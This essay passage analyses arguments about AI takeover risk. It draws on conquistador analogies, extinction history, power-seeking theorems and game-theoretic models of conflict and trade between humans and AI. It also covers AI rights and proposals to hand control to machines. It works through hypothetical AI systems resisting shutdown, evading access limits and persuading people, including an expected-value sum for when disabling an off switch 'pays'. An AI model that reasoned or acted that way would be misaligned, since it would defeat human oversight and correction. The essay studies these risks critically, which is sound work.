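Kokotajlo knew about Cortés's allies and treats them as evidence of diplomatic skill. That is reasonable, but it changes what we can conclude from the case, because Cortés gained power mainly by joining a rebellion of people who already had a lot of it. An AI system that tried to do the same would need human groups that hated each other more than they feared the AI, and such groups are unfortunately easy to find.

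A second objection is that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox devastated Mexico, and Pizarro arrived during an epidemic and a civil war. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés was well into his campaign, that it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that Albuquerque had no epidemic to help him. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading several history books had not changed his overall opinion. His reply is fairly good for Cortés but weaker for Pizarro, because the Inca civil war probably began after an epidemic killed the emperor.

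The weapons may also have mattered more than Kokotajlo allows. Horses, steel and trained infantry formations had long been used in Europe and Asia but were new to the Americas. In the Indian Ocean, Portuguese ships could defeat almost any other ship. If so, the lesson would be more about a large lead in technology than about cunning.

He also chose only successful conquests. He says the conquistadors did not have many failed attempts for each success, but some expeditions failed badly. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had once been sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Albuquerque himself failed to capture Aden in 1513, which left the entrance to the Red Sea open to his rivals. The three conquests show a small force can sometimes defeat a large state, but we would have to count the failures to know how often.

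### Extinction without intelligence

Four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, made a broader argument in the magazine Noema in 2023, that superior intelligence does not decide which species die out. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of which were surely more intelligent than a plant.

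The plants show that a species can destroy others without intelligence, but intelligence could still help a species do so. Humans differ from other animals in intelligence far more than most species differ from each other. Once that difference became large, the fate of many other species came to depend on what humans did. Richards and colleagues accept that humans have caused extinctions.

Their better argument is that AI depends on people. They say one species usually wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it or altering its environment. AI does none of these independently, because people supply its electricity and chips and build its data centres. A superintelligent system would presumably recognise this and try to preserve us. It could do without us only if mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories were all fully automated, which would take a long time and give people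 many chances to intervene.

Butler expected machines to treat us kindly because they would depend on us, and he compared our future position to that of horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, when farms and cities relied on them, and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and trucks had replaced them. People's dependence on horses had protected them, but the horses could not control how long it lasted.

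Richards and colleagues are right that robotics is far behind and that full automation would be hard to miss. But people might see it happening and still not stop it, because each automated mine or factory will save its owner money. By the time the last one opens, people may have lost much of their influence over companies and governments. A machine could also pay or persuade people to do physical work for it, much as Cortés relied on local fighters. Richards and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise manipulation, which would help, though probably less against a system much better at persuasion than people are.

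Klotz asks whether general intelligence even helps a species survive. Horseshoe crabs have existed for about 450 million years, some 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. After the asteroid impact that killed the large dinosaurs, small animals with flexible diets did best, and palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped. Larger-brained mammals also face a greater risk of extinction today because they reproduce slowly. Humans have invented nuclear weapons and may be able to engineer pandemics. Klotz uses the term "existential risk paradox" for the idea that only general intelligence seems to create threats to the survival of the species that has it.

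The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because it sets a whole lineage of many species against a single species. Nearly all the species that ever lived are extinct, and nearly all of them lacked general intelligence. The mass extinctions are also weak evidence, since no animal alive at the time could have predicted or deflected an asteroid. Klotz concedes this but replies that there is still no positive evidence that intelligence helps. Slow reproduction is a problem for elephants, but software can be copied in minutes.

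The paradox is harder to dismiss. Klotz argues that even a well-aligned AI would, like us, gain new powers faster than it learned to predict their effects. If so, Russell's problem would not be the only one to solve. But intelligence that endangers its owner can still endanger others. Humans may turn out to be a short-lived species, but we have already wiped out other species.

### Capability and power

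In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether greater intelligence leads to control. They distinguish what a system can do (its capability) from its ability to change the world around it (its power). The best chess program is far better at chess than any person, but its only power is to choose the next move. Among people, too, exceptional ability in a field such as physics rarely brings military power.

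People can limit a system's power without making it less intelligent. A company can let an agent prepare payments without letting it send them, or give it access only to the files a task requires. Engineers have long built other dangerous machines with limits, alarms and emergency stops. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want safety work to focus on preventing AI systems from gaining too much power, instead of assuming that a capable system will have it.

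Capability does not automatically bring power, but it can make power easier to gain. A system that can find security flaws may be able to give itself access nobody intended, and a persuasive one may be able to talk someone into granting it. People also have commercial reasons to grant access freely, because an agent that has to ask permission for every payment saves less time. As a system becomes more capable, it is harder to guarantee that it can't get around the limits on its access.

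The physicist Michael Nielsen worries more about the people who use AI. He argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, whether or not a machine ever escapes control. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them scientists. The cult came to want an apocalypse, and police found enough of the nerve gas sarin to kill over four million people, but its attacks killed dozens. Nielsen fears that superintelligent advisers would supply the competence the cult lacked.

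If Nielsen is right, a perfectly obedient machine could still leave most people at someone else's mercy. The gorilla problem leaves this case out because it treats humans as a single group. But the threat to gorillas comes from particular poachers and mining companies, and some humans would likewise gain power from AI while others lost it.

### Why a machine might have reason to compete

A very intelligent machine might have no interest in controlling anyone. The psychologist Steven Pinker says that stories about AI takeovers project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and Yann LeCun has argued that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Both are right that intelligence does not imply ambition. Language models, unlike humans and chimpanzees, did not evolve to compete for food and mates.

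Russell answers that a machine could compete without any such instinct. Suppose one machine must cure a disease and another must calculate digits of pi. Both would achieve more with more computing power, and neither could do its job if someone switched it off. Staying in operation and gathering resources therefore help with almost any goal, even if nobody made them goals in themselves.

Suppose a machine can either be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal gives each of the ten outcomes a random value, there is a nine in ten chance that the best outcome requires staying on. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind.

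Such results describe a tendency across possible goals, and a particular machine may be an exception. In the example, one goal in ten favours being switched off. Developers train systems to be useful to people rather than picking goals at random, which should make some goals much more likely than others, but they can't yet reliably check which goals a system has learned. The theorem also assumes a machine that always chooses the best action for its goal, which no trained system does.

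Even a machine that would benefit from staying on may not gain enough to resist. Let $V$ be the value of finishing its task, $q$ the chance that someone will switch it off first, and $c$ the cost of disabling the switch, including the risk of getting caught. Disabling the switch pays only if

$$qV > c$$

Suppose a machine gets 100 points for completing a task and a 2-point penalty for resisting being switched off. If the chance of being switched off is 10 per cent, resisting is worthwhile because its expected score is 98 points instead of 90. At 1 per cent, it does better not to resist. An agent that spends an afternoon on someone's tax return therefore has very little reason to resist, while one whose job is to maximise a company's profits over ten years has much more. Developers can also increase the penalty for resisting through monitoring and training.

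Russell proposes to remove the incentive by making machines uncertain about what people want. Suppose a machine estimates a 60 per cent chance that its plan would do 100 points of good and a 40 per cent chance that it would do 100 points of harm. Going ahead is worth 20 points on average. If people can stop the plan and always judge it correctly, leaving them in charge is worth 60, so the machine should want the switch to work. But if they judge correctly only a fraction $a$ of the time, the value of leaving them in charge is

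$$60a - 40(1 - a) = 100a - 40$$

This is more than 20 only if they are right more than 60 per cent of the time. As a machine's judgement improves relative to ours, this reason to defer to us weakens, so developers cannot rely on it alone for a machine that has surpassed us.

Grace's outline of the case for catastrophe begins with the claim that superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed, partly because goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable. Companies already sell agents that pursue tasks for hours. A company that wants to outsell its rivals, or an army that wants to defeat an enemy, will give its machines goals that conflict with other people's. Those goals would give the machines a reason to compete with humans from the start.

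## Competitor or partner

Whitesides left open whether a machine peer would compete with humans or work with them, though his remark about "sharing" suggests he was not hopeful. He also described humans as "renowned for our ability to subjugate other species".

An AI with exactly the same goals as people would be an easy partner, but developers cannot yet be sure of building one. People often cooperate without sharing goals, however. A baker and a customer want different prices but still trade, partly because either can refuse and a court will deal with cheats.

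### Why both sides might attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein ask whether the same arrangement could keep the peace between people and machines. They use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The machines in their model have goals that conflict with ours and can anticipate what people will do. They also have "moderate power", which means they might win a fight against humanity but might also lose it.

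Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. Suppose a system's goals overlap by 40 per cent with those of the company that owns it, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent. The company then has a strong reason to switch off or retrain the old system, which gives the system a reason to resist. Police and governments would side with the company, so a system that resists its owner may end up fighting everyone. Salib and Goldstein therefore treat an attack by either side as an attempt to disable the other permanently.

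Each side can attack the other or ignore it. In this table, the humans' payoff comes first and the AI's second:

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **Humans ignore AI** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. So humans do better by attacking, whatever the AI does, and the same is true of the AI. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

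The numbers are invented and only their order matters, but that order is open to dispute. If a surprise attack would destroy so much that peace was worth more than victory, each side would do best to leave a peaceful opponent alone. Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

Threatening to punish the machine would not help, because a system that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing more to lose. A promise not to delete it might work better. Anthropic made a mild promise of this kind in November 2025, when it committed to keeping the weights (the learned parameters) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

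Suppose humans still make the AI work for them, but the law guarantees it a payoff of $x$ if it obeys. It will obey only if $x$ is more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. Humans keep $5{,}000 - x$, which has to be more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. Any $x$ between 1,000 and 2,000 satisfies both conditions. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no value of $x$ would work, because it would have to be above 1,000 and below 999. Such guarantees are also hard to believe, because humans would gain by breaking them.

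### How trade could change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them, which corporations already have. A contract not to attack would be useless, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But a court can enforce a small trade, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time.

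In their example, a fair trade is worth 3 to each side. Without a court, someone who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 while the other side gets nothing, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. With a court, a cheat pays damages and legal costs and gets at most 2, so both sides do better by keeping the agreement.

A gain of 3 is tiny next to the 5,000 from a successful attack. But the two sides can trade again and again, while an attack ends the relationship. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001. If both expect to trade at least that often, the game becomes:

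| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **Humans trade** | 0 and 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Trading is now the best response to a side that trades. Attacking is still the best response to a side that attacks, so war remains an equilibrium too, and a great deal depends on trust. Let $T$ be the total value of trade to each side and $p$ the probability that the other side will trade. Trading is the better choice if

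$$pT > 5{,}000\,p + 1{,}000\,(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{1{,}000}{T - 4{,}000}$$

A side has to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other will cooperate if trade is worth 6,000, but only 17 per cent sure if it is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant the rights early, before machines are dangerous. People would then be giving up work they could have taken for free, so the machines would have some reason to believe the offer was sincere.

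The figure of 1,667 trades overstates how secure peace is. In the model, an attacker's total payoff is 5,000 however much it has already earned from trade, as though the attack wiped out its past profits. An attacker would more likely keep most of them, so it should compare the gain from attacking only with the profits from future trade.

In an appendix, Salib and Goldstein solve a short version of the game in which each trade earns 4 and a surprise attack earns 10. Three trades earn 12, which is more than the 10 from attacking at the start. But after two trades a player has 8, and can add either 4 by trading again or 10 by attacking. If both sides know the third round is the last, both will want to attack in it, so neither has a reason to wait until then.

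Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace requires a game with no fixed end. They also say that if players value future gains less than present ones, they will generally just need more trades. That is wrong if players are impatient enough. If each trade is worth a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, even an endless series is worth only

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

This is more than 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, trade keeps the peace if its value falls by less than about 20 per cent a year. With one trade a month, the limit is 0.7 per cent. A machine that thinks its developer will probably replace it within a year would be far over either limit.

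### What the bargain depends on

A machine therefore needs fairly stable goals and a future in which to pursue them. If its developer may retrain it next month to pursue different goals, it has little use for a payment due next year. It is also unclear who would own the property, since one model can run as thousands of copies. Salib and Goldstein leave that question open.

Both sides must also expect courts to enforce the rights against whoever is stronger. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and within seven years the federal government had forced most of the Cherokee to leave. The Cherokee also had treaties, but their opponents were much stronger and wanted the land. Humans and machines might have reason to fear the same treatment from each other, machines at first and humans later.

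Salib and Goldstein use another example to show why comparable power helps. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more. If the machine's chance of winning rises to 95 per cent, it can expect 76 per cent from a war and humans only 4. Peace is still possible, but humans would get between 4 and 24 per cent. If the machine were certain to win without destroying anything, it would have no reason to leave humans any resources unless it wanted to keep trading with them.

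A machine more intelligent than people might still gain from working with them for quite a while, because of comparative advantage. That depends on which resource the machine is short of. People can live without AI chips, so a machine short of chips might gain by hiring people to look after its servers. But people need energy to live, so a machine short of energy would gain by taking our share, and could do the work more efficiently itself. The limit on wages that Restrepo derived also counts against a lasting peace, because a machine that can replace people's work cheaply gains little by keeping them around to do it.

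Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would achieve nothing with a machine that had no fear of losing and no use for trade. Rights might help a machine reach that position, because it could spend its earnings on chips, weapons or political influence. They would therefore deny machines any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. Machines might have to log how they used their computing power and could lose their property if they broke the rules. Salib and Goldstein also suggest creating a way to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt the machines much more than it hurt people. These precautions are sensible, but inspectors would have to catch violations by machines that might be much cleverer than they are.

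The historical evidence is mildly encouraging. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict, and research showing that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. But the European powers traded heavily with one another before 1914, and Salib and Goldstein mention the First World War as a possible case of a country attacking because it feared a rival's growing strength. Humans might have the same reason to attack a machine peer that becomes more capable every year. The model gives good reason to expect a partnership while neither side can easily defeat the other, but that period could be short.

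### Whether a superior machine would matter more than we do

The case for trade depends only on how machines behave, so it applies even if they feel nothing. Whether people owe machines anything is a different question. Whitesides observed in 2004 that people recognise various degrees of responsibility toward animals but none toward machines.

*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) argues that an AI could be no different from humans in any morally relevant way, and that it would then deserve similar moral consideration. The paper adds that we would probably have extra duties to such an AI because we created it. This seems right, since parents owe more to their children than to strangers.

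Even if people may put their own species first, as they put their own families first, this would not entitle them to treat other beings however they like. A parent may feed her own child before the neighbour's, but she may not force the neighbour's child to work for her. It is harder to know whether anything could be good or bad for a real machine. Many philosophers would say that nothing can be if the machine has no experiences, however intelligent it is.

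The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that a machine with moral status would have more of it than we do because of its superior abilities. On the view he favours, anyone who can respond to reasons and be accountable for acting on them is a person, and all persons have equal status. This threshold works like the voting age, which gives a sixty-year-old no more votes than a twenty-year-old. So a machine that was wiser and kinder than any human would be more admirable, but its life would not count for more.

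Nicholas Agar, another philosopher, is less confident. We think animals matter more than stones and persons matter more than other animals, so Agar infers that there may be a still higher moral status, held by beings he calls "post-persons". We cannot say what ability would give a being that status, but a mouse could not describe moral accountability either. Many people accept experiments on monkeys that bring large medical benefits to humans. By the same reasoning, post-persons might be justified in sacrificing us for large benefits of their own, even without an emergency. Agar concludes that we should not create them. He was writing about humans with enhanced minds, but a superior machine would raise the same problem.

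Agar's inference rests on very few steps. We would also be unable to describe a higher level if none existed. But it is suspicious that Buchanan's view places the highest threshold just below humans, who proposed it.

Even giving machines equal status could be enough to push humans aside. If eight billion people shared a democracy with 80 billion copies of a machine, each with one vote, humans would have 9 per cent of the votes. A rule for saving as many years of life as possible would favour a machine that could live for 10,000 years over any human patient. People who want to protect humans therefore need to consider how many machines there will be and what they will need, as well as their status.

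### The argument from animals

People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. If machines overtook us, the usual defence, that animals are less intelligent, would have an uncomfortable consequence:

1. Humans may use animals for their own benefit because humans are far more intelligent.
2. If superior intelligence gives this permission, it gives it to any being that is superior, including a machine.
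3. A machine could become as superior to humans as humans are to pigs.
4. So the machine would be allowed to use humans for its own benefit.

Doubting that such a large gap is possible doesn't settle what would be right if it were. A better reply is that we may farm pigs because they fall below a threshold like Buchanan's, not because they are less intelligent than we are. But babies and people with advanced dementia also fall below it, and nobody thinks we may farm them. If we say that they are protected because they belong to our species, a machine could give the same reason for favouring other machines.

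The remaining option is to deny the first premise and hold that a being's suffering matters however intelligent it is. This protects babies and would protect us, at least morally, from a more intelligent machine. It would also condemn most of the ways people now raise pigs and chickens, so it is a demanding position to hold sincerely.

Our treatment of animals does not predict how a machine would treat us. There may be a weak link, though, because developers train language models on human writing, including the reasons people give for using animals. Salib and Goldstein instead take factory farming to show that people seldom grant rights out of kindness when doing so requires sacrifice, which is why they base the case for AI rights on human safety.

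### Legal personhood

A legal person is anything that can have its own legal rights and duties, such as the right to own property or sue someone. It doesn't need a mind. Companies are legal persons, and in 2017 New Zealand gave the same status to the Whanganui River. Governments grant the status when it is useful, so an AI system could in principle have it without anyone deciding whether the system is conscious.

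So far, lawmakers have mostly rejected legal personhood for AI. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons". More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, partly because manufacturers could use the change to escape liability, and the Commission did not propose it. Idaho ruled out personhood for AI in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient, barring them from owning property, marrying or managing companies, and keeping their owners and developers responsible for any harm.

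Such laws forbid what Salib and Goldstein recommend. Legislators have a good reason for them, because a company could otherwise put an AI system with no money in charge of a dangerous business and leave the victims with nobody who could pay compensation. Compulsory insurance could solve that problem, but a ban is also easier to repeal than rights are to take away from machines that already own property and employ people. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would unite to withdraw the rights if machines did something terrible, but by then it might be too late. It makes sense to wait before giving these rights to current systems, which remember little and whose goals can change whenever a developer retrains them.

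### Making way for machines, or letting them rule

Some people think humans should let artificial beings replace them. In 2017 the philosopher Shiller argued in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that we should let our species die out once we can create artificial beings with much better lives. Shiller assumes these beings could have everything that matters in a human life, such as love and creativity, without our illnesses or cruelty.

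Shiller's argument starts from the common belief that it would be wrong to ruin the climate for our own profit. Our choices today affect which people will meet and have children, so most of the people who suffered in a ruined climate would never have existed otherwise. If ruining the climate still wrongs the future, our duty must be to make life good for whoever exists, not to protect particular individuals. Shiller sees no principled reason why this duty should forbid us to make the future worse but not require us to make it better, if we can do so with fairly little sacrifice. Land and energy are limited, and artificial beings might use them to live much better lives than ours. Shiller therefore concludes that "the good and decent thing" would be to have artificial children instead of human ones.

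Each generation would be smaller than the last, but nobody would have to die early or go without children against their will. The final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. Shiller does not claim that we would be obliged to do this. To people who value human diversity, he replies that artificial beings could be more varied than we are, and that a few small human communities could remain.

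But the sacrifice would probably not be small. Many people want children and grandchildren more than almost anything else, and want the things they care about to outlast them. The argument also works only if machines can be conscious. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that they can, and that their lives would then be three times as good as ours. Each machine life would be worth 1.5 human lives on average, so a simple calculation favours replacement. But if machines turned out not to be conscious, nobody would be left to enjoy anything or to correct the mistake. Waiting a century to find out would use up very little of a future that might last for millions of years. So even someone who accepts Shiller's principle has a good reason not to act on it soon.

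Teslo reports in November 2026 that she has overheard people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took our place. She considers this view much less common than "handoverism", the wish to let AI direct humanity's future. A man who builds AI at one of the large companies told her that permanent disempowerment was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence exists. By her account, the writer Scott Alexander would let a godlike AI choose its own direction, and humanity's, once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how we could ever determine that an AI is fully aligned.

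An essay from the research group Forethought argues on moral grounds that if people hand over control to AI, they should choose systems that think deeply about ethics and act on their conclusions. Otherwise the moral mistakes of the twenty-first century might become permanent. The danger is real, since educated people once defended slavery, and factory farming may be a mistake on a similar scale. The essay notes that one can accept this argument and still think handing over control would be a bad idea.

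It is also a reason for caution, because the machines that improved most on our morality would be the hardest for us to check. We could follow an AI's argument that pigs matter more than we thought and decide whether we agreed. But if an AI reached Shiller's conclusion by an argument too long for anyone to understand, we could not tell whether the conclusion was a moral discovery or the result of a fault in the AI's training.

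Teslo's objection would remain even if the AI were benevolent, because she wants people to keep deciding their own future. An AI that cared about people would have to take that wish seriously, and might refuse to rule permanently or insist that people keep a way to remove it. But they could use that power only if some of them still knew how to run the courts and the electricity grid, and if they could get information that the AI had not selected. They would need the same abilities to be its partner, because if they could not survive without the AI, they would have to accept whatever terms it offered.
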